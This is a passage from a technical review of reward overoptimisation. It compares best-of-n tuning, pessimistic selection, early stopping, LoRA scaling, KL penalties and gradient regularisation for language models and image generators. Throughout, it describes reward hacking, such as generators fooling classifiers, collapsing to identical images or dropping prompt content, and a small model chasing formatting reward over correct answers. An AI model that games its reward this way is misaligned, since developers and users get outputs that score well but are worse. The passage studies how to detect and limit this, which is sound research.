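The researchers' simplest test uses a formula instead of a model. True reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so the best answers are at the 92nd percentile of the proxy. Expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)). It rises from 0.19 for a single draw to a peak of 0.68 at either 12 or 13 draws, then falls to 0.32 at 80. HedgeTune found this peak. As in the 2022 scaling law, missing the peak by a factor of two lowers true reward only a little. Six draws and 25 draws both give about 0.60.

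A second test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open language model. The researchers built a proxy that matched the true reward except that it reversed the ranking of the top summaries. They measured success by the chance of picking a summary at least 10% better than a random one. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 or more draws.

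The most realistic test reused data from Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers to each prompt. The proxies had 44 million weights and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some of them on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. The true reward came from an AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences. Where true reward rose and then fell, any of the three schemes, once tuned, reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model.

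These proxies were tiny by current standards, but Khalaf and colleagues report in their conference slides that tuning also countered reward hacking with reward models of 8 billion weights. They tested this on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of difficult questions with known answers.

### A selection rule that more draws do not harm

HedgeTune searches for the number of answers beyond which best-of-n gets worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead change the selection rule so that finding this number matters less, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*.

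They begin with a limit that applies to every selection method. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers. If good answers make up only 1/C of that output, the squared error on them can be C times the average, so a reward model that is accurate overall can be off by √C · ε exactly where it matters. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases in which it falls short of a policy that gives the good answers by at least

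¼ · √C · ε

With ε = 0.02, the shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.05 if one answer in 100 is good and 0.25 if one in 2,500 is. No choice of n can avoid this shortfall. Reducing it requires a better reward model or a reference policy that writes good answers more often.

Best-of-n can match the limit, up to constant factors, if n is well chosen and the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to every answer that the better policy might produce. If the reference policy does this only on average, best-of-n can fall short of the limit. In either case, quality can provably fall once n passes a critical value.

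Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, discounts high scores on rare answers. It targets the policy that maximises proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty, the kind Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. With this penalty, the weight given to an answer is zero below a threshold score and rises linearly above it, whereas a KL penalty makes the weight rise exponentially. The method approximates this policy by rejection sampling, which draws answers and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score.

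More draws then bring the output closer to a fixed target, whereas in best-of-n they push it towards ever higher scores. Huang and colleagues prove that the method can match their limit and that, once n passes a point set by the strength of the penalty, increasing it further does not make performance worse. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Accuracy did not fall with the pessimistic method, and the proxy reward stopped rising.

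The developer still has to choose the penalty's strength. Huang and colleagues found the results fairly insensitive to this choice, but the ideal value depends on the reward model's error, and measuring that error requires true scores.

### Pooling several models

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune from one scorer to several. Its "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP) gives each candidate answer a weighted sum of scores, which may come from reward models or language models. A language model's score is the log-probability it assigns to the answer. Soft best-of-n then uses the weighted sum to choose among the candidates.

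Calibration starts with every weight at 1. The developer collects candidate answers to a small set of questions, obtains the true reward of each, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true reward of the selected answers. Weights can become negative. HedgeTune is roughly the special case in which the reference policy keeps a weight of 1 and a single reward model gets a weight of zero or more.

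Negative weights helped in a test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The researchers paired an answering model that was right 63.4% of the time on its own with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. When a reward model was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the HedgeTune-like version gave it no weight. The unrestricted version gave it a negative weight, which improved accuracy by treating the answers the reward model scored highest as probably wrong.

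On GSM8K, the researchers pooled four small language models, calibrated the weights on 200 problems and tested on the other 1,119. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 20 to 200 draws for the columns that involve selection:

| Model writing the answers | One sampled answer | Best-of-n with the best scorer | Calibrated pool, top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
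| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement over a single answer came from selecting among several answers. Calibration added at most about three points, and nothing when the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the answers. When the two weakest models wrote them, Phi-3.5-mini received by far the largest weight, which means much of the gain came from using a stronger model as the judge.

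Adding scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino show this in a simplified model with two possible answers. If each scorer alone is right 69% of the time, four independent scorers together are right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, four reach only 74%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

### How small the calibration set can be

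The main objection to all these methods is that they need some access to true reward, and developers use reward models because they lack that access. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that calibration happens only once, on a small set, and the proxy can then handle every later question. A judge too expensive to score every candidate in daily use might still score a few thousand.

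The reply is most convincing where answers are easy to check. The GSM8K test required up to 40,000 true scores, for 200 problems with up to 200 candidates each, but a program could produce them by comparing each result with the known solution. Collecting 40,000 human judgements would cost about $12,000 at the roughly 30 cents each that AlpacaFarm paid.

The number of scores needed also depends on how rare exploits are. If one answer in 100 is an exploit, as in the earlier example, a set of 200 scored answers would contain no exploits 13% of the time. If one in 10,000 were, the set would contain none 98% of the time, and true reward would seem to keep rising over the whole range of n that the developer could measure. That mistake is nearly harmless if the developer then draws 200 answers or fewer, but a developer who drew 10,000 would pick an exploit 63% of the time. A calibration set can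 therefore justify a choice of n only up to about the number of answers it contains, and only for the policy, reward model and kind of question that produced it.

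## Image generators: stopping, shrinking the update and penalising drift compared

Unlike best-of-n, training changes a model's weights. To limit overoptimisation, a developer can keep an early checkpoint, penalise drift during training, or shrink the finished update. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) compared all three on one image generator.

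### Diffusion models and their reward models

Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is a *diffusion model*. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps, guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image. The network learns to do this from captioned images of very mixed quality, so developers often train it further against a reward model.

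This research often uses four reward models. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), PickScore and ImageReward also use the prompt, and were trained on people's preferences between generated images. HPSv2's data came from annotators, and PickScore's came from people using a web app to generate images. All four build on CLIP or a similar network that links images with text.

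None of these reward models is very reliable. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had three people check whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. Given a matching and a non-matching image for the same prompt, PickScore ranked the matching one higher about 79% of the time when the prompt named two objects, and 73% of the time when it specified a number of one object. For ImageReward, the figures were 77% and 66%.

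### Why following the gradient exploits a reward quickly

Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's score for each image. But a reward model is a neural network, so a developer can also calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the score. The denoising steps are differentiable too, so the calculation can continue back through them to the generator's weights. The developer can then update the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest, without having to estimate that direction from many scored samples.

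Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score in 48 minutes that took reinforcement learning about 23 hours on the same hardware.

The gradient leads to exploits just as directly. Clark and colleagues showed this deliberately by training their generator to draw animals, such as a mouse, that an image classifier would label as a cat. The generator mostly kept each animal's shape and added cat-like textures, which were enough to fool the classifier. The first version of AlignProp followed the gradient through all 50 denoising steps, and within two passes through the training prompts its generator produced the same image for every prompt.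 The final version follows the gradient through a random number of steps.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as less prone to overoptimisation but needing more samples. Part of that difference in overoptimisation may be due to speed, since a slower method has changed the model less by the time training ends.

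Overoptimised generators tend to fail in recognisable ways:

- **Repeated images.** Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, then became nearly identical.
- **One style.** Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less like photographs.
- **Lost prompt content.** DRaFT models sometimes drew detailed scenes when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Kim and colleagues saw missing objects, extra objects and wrong counts.

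A generator can produce repetitive images even if the reward model makes no errors. These reward models score each image separately, so the generator gets the highest average score by always producing its best-scoring image. If the reward model also ignores the prompt, that can be the same image for every prompt.

### Three remedies on one generator

For their comparison, Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 and scored its images with PickScore, which they had not used in training. If the HPSv2 score rises while PickScore falls, the generator is probably exploiting HPSv2. They trained only rank-32 LoRA weights, for 10,000 steps.

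Other runs in the same paper suggest that gains can be specific to the reward model used in training. Training on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain.

For early stopping, the team evaluated checkpoints from different points in the run. For LoRA scaling, they multiplied the finished update by a constant below 1. For the KL penalty, they added this term to the training loss:

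β · ‖ε_trained − ε_original‖²

Here ε_trained and ε_original are the noise predictions of the trained and original models. The term is a squared distance because a standard denoising step draws from a normal distribution, and the predicted noise determines the mean of that distribution. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

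LoRA scaling generalised better to PickScore than either early checkpoints or the penalty. Tuning the scaling factor or choosing a checkpoint also takes less compute than tuning the penalty, because a developer can try any number of either after a single training run, while each new penalty strength β requires another run. Each run took about eight hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so trying five penalty strengths would take about 40 hours on that hardware.

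The team also trained the same generator for twice as long on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then multiplied the finished update by 0.75. They suggest that users could adjust this factor when generating images, much as they already adjust how strongly the prompt guides the result.

### Why scaling can beat stopping

Reducing the scaling factor λ from 1 to 0 moves the weights in a straight line back to the original model, and in DRaFT the images changed smoothly along the way. Early stopping instead uses the weights from an earlier point in training, so how well it works depends on the order in which the model learned things.

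Suppose, as an invented example, that training makes a useful change of size u and an exploit of size x. Both start at 0 and reach 1 by the end. True quality is u − x², so a small exploit does little harm, but the finished model is no better than the original. If scaling shrinks both changes in proportion, quality becomes λ − λ², which peaks at 0.25 when λ is one half. The best checkpoint may be better or worse than that:

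| Course of training | Quality of best checkpoint | Quality of best scaled model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit develops first (u = x²) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both develop together (u = x) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Useful change develops first (u = √x) | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The generator may have picked up HPSv2's quirks early in training, which would explain the DRaFT result, but Clark and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, their ranking of the remedies could reverse for a reward model whose exploits take longer to find.

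The KL penalty may instead have done poorly because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step. The LoRA update acts at every step, and they found that the update had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps to change an image substantially. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, early steps mainly determine an image's content and late steps its fine detail. A penalty on the last step would therefore mostly restrain changes in detail, and a penalty on every step might have done better.

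### Two attempts to prevent repetition

Clark and colleagues also tried to keep the images varied by changing the reward. They first added dropout to the aesthetic predictor, which switches off a random selection of its units each time it scores an image. In principle, this makes it harder for the generator to rely on a quirk of particular units. Even with a dropout rate of 0.95, the generator collapsed to similar images. Dropout adds no reward for variety, so the generator can still do best by repeating whichever image scores highest on average across the random selections.

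They then added a reward for differences between images in the same training batch, measured either pixel by pixel or with a network that estimates how different two images look to people. Neither measure gave satisfactory results. Weighting the second measure heavily made the images more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them overly stylised.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

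PickScore is a questionable substitute for true quality in this experiment. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, and both were trained on people's preferences between generated images, so they probably share some errors. An exploit that raised both scores would look like a real improvement. Clark and colleagues themselves call the measure approximate.

The comparison also doesn't test whether training fewer weights helps, because every run used LoRA with the same rank and the team varied only the size of the finished update. Even in the runs without a remedy, the optimiser mildly restrained the update by steadily pulling the LoRA weights towards zero, and therefore the model towards the original.

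AlignProp compares LoRA with full training. After 100 epochs, or passes through the prompts, a version that trained about 800,000 LoRA weights had an HPSv2 score of 3.30, and a version that trained the whole network, about 800 million weights, scored 3.09 (both on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues). LoRA therefore did not hinder raising the proxy reward. The comparison has no separate measure of quality, so it can't show which version exploited HPSv2 more.

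### Early stopping in practice

Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training at the seventh epoch when using rewards that ignore the prompt, such as the aesthetic score. They write that the images can stop matching their prompts beyond a certain score. However, their main table gives an aesthetic score of 8.94 after 100 epochs, compared with 5.73 for the original model. If they counted epochs the same way in both cases, the 8.94 comes from a model trained far past their stopping point.

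In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator from Apple on HPSv2, using a method similar to DRaFT but updating all of the model's weights. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped early, after 4,800 steps. Two measures that were not part of the reward also improved over this stage of training. The average PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1, and the score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear correctly, rose from 79.0 to 82.9.

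One measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), worsened from 22.5 to 32.2. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and Chen and colleagues consider it less reliable after fine-tuning, which shifts the kinds of image a model produces. They don't explain how they chose the stopping point or show what happened with longer training, so their results show that a stopped model can be good but not how much stopping contributed. They could also have tried scaling down the update, which doesn't require LoRA because a developer who keeps the original weights can use any point on the line between them and the final weights.

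Kim and colleagues chose checkpoints with the same reward model they used for training. They counted how many generated images scored higher than the original model's images, and kept the earliest checkpoint at which this number peaked. The number cannot grow once every image scores higher, so this rule can end training while the average score is still rising. But any blind spot in the reward model affects both the training and the decision of when to stop.

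Their human evaluation shows the effect of such a blind spot. They had built a reward that was better at judging whether an image matched its prompt. Reinforcement learning with this reward produced images that matched their prompts much better but looked worse. The team suspects this happened because they tuned the reward on human labels that were mainly about matching the prompt. A stopping rule based on that reward could not detect the loss of visual quality.

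### What the 2026 studies found about timing

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tracked eight quality measures and their own artifact detector while training Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece, as a language model writes text, rather than by denoising. With HPSv2 as the reward, the measures collapsed shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Measures of whether the images contained the right objects had already been falling while HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, so a developer who waited for an obvious collapse would have stopped too late.

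On a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, training on HPSv2 raised the overall score of the Janus-Pro model with 1 billion weights from 0.28 to 0.36. It lowered the score of the model with 7 billion weights from 0.47 to 0.45, because better aesthetics did not make up for losses in realism and consistency with the prompt.

Hong and colleagues also found distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, under every reward they tried. They then tested whether reward models could detect such flaws, using 202 pairs of images in which only one image was flawed. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. ImageReward scored it higher in 133, with seven ties, but the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. Choosing a checkpoint by its aesthetic score could therefore favour one with more distorted images.

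Exploits can also appear early when the reward comes from an automatic check of the image's contents. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on GenEval often led to this problem, with simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards at once delayed the problem and made it milder, but it could still return if training ran long enough. The paper therefore calls early stopping "an important practical safeguard". *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping before the collapse does not address the causes of reward hacking.

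Stopping at a fixed score is not reliable either. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several reinforcement learning methods and stopped each one when its aesthetic score was close to 6. The table compares the original model with DDPO, a widely used method; DPOK, which includes a KL penalty; and their own method, SGPO, which applies the preference reward only in the middle denoising steps. Higher is better in every column except FID.

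| Model | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 | – |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 | 95 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.643 | 63 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.653 | 49 |

A stopping threshold that is safe for one training method can be too high for another. When DDPO and DPOK raised the aesthetic score by half a point, all three of the other preference scores fell, so by these measures a threshold of 6 was already too high for them. SGPO improved two of the three at almost the same aesthetic score, and Yan and colleagues found that it still performed well until the aesthetic score reached about 7.

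The effect of DPOK's penalty is harder to judge. DPOK kept the images more varied than DDPO did and had a much lower FID, but its ImageReward score was worse. The missing FID for the original model suggests that its images were the reference. If so, a low FID partly reflects how little a model has changed, which favours any method that penalises drift.

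## Whether a drift penalty does the same work as stopping: Flow-GRPO, 2025

Clark and colleagues got poor results from a drift penalty, but they applied it only to the last denoising step. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues penalised drift at every step, and trained the same image generator with and without the penalty on three rewards. They concluded that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". Gao and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two were roughly equivalent for language models.

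### Three rewards, with and without a penalty

The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a *flow matching* model. It works much like a diffusion model, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the image should change. Once the initial noise is chosen, the denoising steps normally involve no randomness. Reinforcement learning needs randomness to try different results, so Liu and colleagues added noise at each step and corrected the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same.

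Flow-GRPO uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm related to PPO. The generator draws 24 images for each prompt. An image's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely. As in Clark and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty is based on a squared distance, here between velocity predictions.

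Fixed rules determine two of the three rewards:

- **GenEval.** An object detector finds the objects in the image, and a program checks their number, colours and positions. For a counting prompt, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75.
- **Text rendering.** A program reads the text in the image and counts the edits needed to turn it into the requested text. One wrong letter out of ten gives a reward of 0.9.
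- **PickScore.** This is the only learned preference model of the three.

The detector and the text reader are neural networks and make mistakes, but neither predicts what people like. The two rule-based rewards also don't measure whether an image looks good, so Liu and colleagues measured quality separately, on a varied set of other prompts. One measure, DeQA, uses a language model that takes images as input to rate distortion, damaged textures and similar flaws.

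| Reward and penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
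| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering and 21.72 on PickScore. Training on GenEval raised that score to 0.95 both with and without the penalty, but image quality collapsed without the penalty and hardly changed with it. The text rendering runs followed the same pattern, though quality fell less without the penalty.

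Training on PickScore without a drift penalty did not lower the quality scores. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because PickScore overlaps with their quality measures. But the penalty did keep the images varied. Without it, they converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The quality measures could not detect this because they rate one image at a time.

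The penalty slowed training, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tuned the penalty's coefficient to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, settling on 0.04 for the two rule-based rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. All the runs trained rank-32 LoRA weights, so LoRA alone did not prevent the damage.

### Equal reward and equal divergence

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons and can both occur in a single experiment. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence and found that a penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared policies at the same proxy reward.

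For example, the gold reward on the invented reinforcement learning curve used earlier is d(1 − 0.4 · log d), which peaks at about 20 nats. Suppose the proxy reward equals d without a penalty and 1.25d with one.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, long training | 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| KL penalty | 64 | 10 | 1.35 |
| No penalty, stopped earlier | 64 | 8 | 1.35 |

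At a proxy reward of 10, the penalised policy is clearly better because it has drifted less far past the peak. But stopping the unpenalised run at 64 nats gives the same gold reward, so the penalty has no advantage over stopping if only the gold reward matters.

The penalty does have an advantage when the proxy reward measures something users want, as GenEval does. Someone who asks for four giraffes wants the right number as well as a clean picture, and DeQA rates only image quality. A generator stopped early enough to keep its image quality might still draw the wrong number of giraffes. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the gold reward was supposed to cover everything of value, so a higher proxy reward at the same gold reward was no improvement.

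The penalty may work partly because of the extra training time. GenEval doesn't score the background, so nothing in an unpenalised run corrects a background that gets worse as a side effect of learning to count. A penalty discourages every such change and, with enough training, can undo the ones that don't increase the reward, whereas stopping early only limits how many build up.

The experiments also differ in their models, their rewards and possibly in how well the training algorithm limits each update. GRPO uses PPO's limit, which stops reinforcing a well-rewarded step once the ratio of its probability under the new policy to that under the old policy rises slightly above 1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that this limit malfunctions in flow models because the ratio tends to fall below 1. In their Flow-GRPO runs, the upper limit never took effect. The KL penalty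 may therefore have restrained updates in a way that PPO's own limit did in the language-model runs.

Wang and colleagues corrected the ratio, balanced the size of the updates across denoising steps, and trained without a KL penalty. After 480 steps of training on text, the original method scored 0.94 on the task and the corrected method scored 0.93. An average of three other image scores, scaled so that the untrained model scored 1, was 0.88 with the original method and 0.99 with the corrected one. People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred the corrected method's image quality. But the corrected method used a third of the original's learning rate, so smaller updates may account for some of the difference.

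To test the penalty directly against early stopping, researchers could train one model from the same starting point at several penalty strengths, including zero, and save checkpoints often. For each checkpoint, they would record the proxy reward, the KL divergence and ratings from people who see several images per prompt, so that repetition lowers the ratings. If, for every penalised checkpoint, some unpenalised checkpoint had at least as high a reward and rating, stopping would do everything the penalty does. The researchers would need to test both a rule-based and a learned reward, with several runs of each, because Gao and colleagues found their own result sensitive to training settings.

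Liu and colleagues compared learning curves, but they reported only one non-zero penalty strength per reward and relied on automatic quality measures. Their table of scores doesn't show whether the unpenalised generator still produced good images when it first reached 0.95.

### What the penalty preserved, prompt by prompt

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested the Flow-GRPO team's released LoRA checkpoints. They generated 32 images for each of 553 GenEval prompts outside the training set, and counted an image as correct only if it contained exactly the requested objects. The original model was correct 51% of the time, the model trained with a drift penalty 91%, and the model trained without one 92%.

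The two trained models had similar averages, but their success rates differed by more than 10 percentage points on 117 prompts. The unpenalised model was ahead on 62 of these and the penalised model on 55. Training lowered the success rate by more than 10 points on ten prompts without the penalty and on one prompt with it. For "a cow and a horse", the original model succeeded 9 times out of 32, the penalised model 30 times and the unpenalised model 3 times. The unpenalised model also gave every image the same pale background.

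The penalty also blocked some gains in reward, because it keeps the model close to the original even where the original does badly. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classes as a teddy bear. GenEval counts that as a different object. The penalised model still draws the toy and fails all 32 times, while the unpenalised model draws an animal and succeeds all 32 times.

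The penalty did not fully preserve variety either. Zhang and Liu used a vision network to measure the average distance between images generated from the same prompt. Training with the penalty reduced this distance from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of the drop could reflect fewer failed images, which vary a lot, but the distance among correct images alone fell almost as much, from 0.34 to 0.24.

Flow-GRPO's most useful result for early stopping concerns the order in which the model learns. On most skills, training made the model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. For prompts that weren't about spatial relations, choosing the best of eight images from the original model, as scored by the same detector, recovered 90% of the improvement. But on 31 of the 100 spatial-relation prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original model never succeeded in 32 attempts, while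 the released penalised model succeeded 93% of the time.

This ability appeared late in training. In a smaller run of their own, trained only on relation prompts and with a KL penalty, Zhang and Liu tracked 13 prompts that the original model had never solved and whose objects all appeared in the training prompts. The success rate was 3% after 26,000 training images, 14% after 44,000 and 45% after 78,000. Stopping such a run early would keep mainly the gains that best-of-n sampling could also have provided, and lose those that need training. This was a single run, and the detector that supplied the reward was also the only measure of success.

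Zhang and Liu also scaled down the penalised model's LoRA update. The model was right 77% of the time with half the update, 87% with three quarters and 92% with the full update, all on the same set of images. They did not measure image quality at the two reduced settings or scale down the unpenalised checkpoint's update, so it is unknown whether scaling would have repaired that checkpoint.

### How much drift a given reward requires

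Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, compared how much drift accompanied the rewards from several training methods. Their method replaces GRPO's faulty limit on the size of each update with one based on the exact KL divergence between the old and new policies. Once this divergence exceeds a threshold, the method blocks updates that would push the policy further away but still allows those that bring it back. A separate KL penalty can limit the total drift.

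They trained on GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, and tested image quality on unrelated prompts. With every method, quality on those prompts rose and then fell. The table gives results at the end of training for FLUX.2, a generator with 9 billion weights. All the runs used LoRA.

| Method | GenEval2 score | KL divergence from original (thousandths) | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts |
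|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.4 | 0 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 1.07 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 0.77 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 0.17 | 21.27 | 0.285 |

The three methods reached nearly the same reward, but their drift differed by up to a factor of six, and the model that drifted most produced the worst images. A fixed reward is therefore a poor stopping point, as Yan and colleagues' runs had already suggested. GRPO-Guard did much worse here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so its advantage may not carry over to other models and rewards.

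Ping and colleagues then tried three strengths of KL penalty while training FLUX.2 simultaneously on GenEval2, PickScore, HPSv2 and a measure of how well images match their prompts. A moderate coefficient of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2, and the run finished with a higher GenEval2 score than the run without a penalty, with no other reward ending lower. With several rewards, a penalty can apparently stop the easiest one from dominating the early updates and so change what the model learns later, which ending a run early cannot do. The sweep shows a better balance among proxies, but because it measured only training rewards, it does not show whether people would have preferred the images.

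### Gradient regularisation and other rivals

*Gradient regularisation* penalises the size of the gradient rather than the policy's drift. The gradient is the vector of how the training objective responds to a small change in each weight, so the penalty favours flat regions, where such changes make little difference. The policy can move far from the reference policy as long as it ends up in a flat region. An exploit that depends on finely tuned weights would be hard to sustain there.

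*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares four approaches on Qwen 2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights: no restraint, a KL penalty, a KL penalty with *reference resets*, and gradient regularisation without a KL penalty. A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one during training, so the penalty then limits drift from that newer policy instead of the original.

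Training without restraint usually improved the starting policy only modestly. The KL penalty worked fairly well, resets sometimes worked better, and gradient regularisation did best in most cases. Its advantage was largest with weaker reward models. With the strongest reward model, where there was less reward hacking to prevent, resets did slightly better.

Gradient regularisation also helped with a rule-based reward. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, part of the reward was for correct formatting. Without regularisation, the smallest model optimised mainly for formatting and gave fewer correct answers. Gradient regularisation prevented this. These results suggest that distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to harm, since a policy free to move away from the reference did better than one held close to it.

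*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys several methods that change the KL penalty itself when training image generators. DiverseGRPO applies a stronger penalty in the early denoising steps, which determine an image's layout, and relaxes it later. It raised a measure of variety by 13% to 18% at the same quality. GARDO concentrates its penalty on images whose reward is uncertain, and updates the reference model during training.

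DDRL reverses the direction of the divergence and measures it from real data. The usual KL(π ‖ π₀) stays fairly small when a policy stops producing some outputs. If the original model draws ten compositions equally often, a policy that draws only one of them has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. In the other direction, dropping even one of the ten makes the divergence infinite. A reversed penalty should therefore better protect variety, which was the weak point of the PickScore runs.

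### When a small divergence guarantees nothing

A developer who limits KL divergence, whether with a penalty or by stopping early, assumes that a policy close to the reference policy can't have gained much from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that this assumption fails when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Take the set of outputs whose proxy reward is above some high value t, and suppose that only errors produce such rewards. Let p be the set's probability under the reference policy. If a new policy raises this to q and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of outputs alone, the KL divergence is

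q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Now let q be 1/t, so that the policy produces outputs with more extreme rewards less often. The drift penalty depends on how rare these outputs were under the reference policy, whose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| t | Share of outputs above t in the new policy | Heavy tail: rise in average proxy reward | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: rise in average proxy reward | Light tail: KL (nats) |
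|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.6 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

Under the light tail, raising the average proxy reward by 1 requires close to 1 nat of KL divergence at high t. Under the heavy tail, much larger gains require almost none. If the policy shifts so that one output in 10,000 has a proxy reward above a million, the average proxy reward rises by about 200 with less than 0.002 nats of divergence. True quality does not improve, because the policy has changed only those rare outputs, and only to exploit an error in the proxy reward.

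No KL budget above zero rules out such a policy, and neither does a penalty of any fixed strength, since the proxy gain can outweigh the penalty. A developer who stopped at the budget and saw a large rise in proxy reward would have no reason to believe that any of the rise reflected a real improvement.

A very small KL budget still limits the harm. If quality lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that average quality can fall by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 0.07 at 0.01 nats and 0.71 at 1 nat. From 2 nats upwards it is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any fall in quality. OpenAI mentioned about 10 nats for summarisation, which is far above that. At such distances, only measuring true quality can show whether the policy has become worse.

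Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested, but they warn that future rewards may have them, because such tails are common in real-world quantities. A reward based on sales or page views, for example, could occasionally take enormous values.

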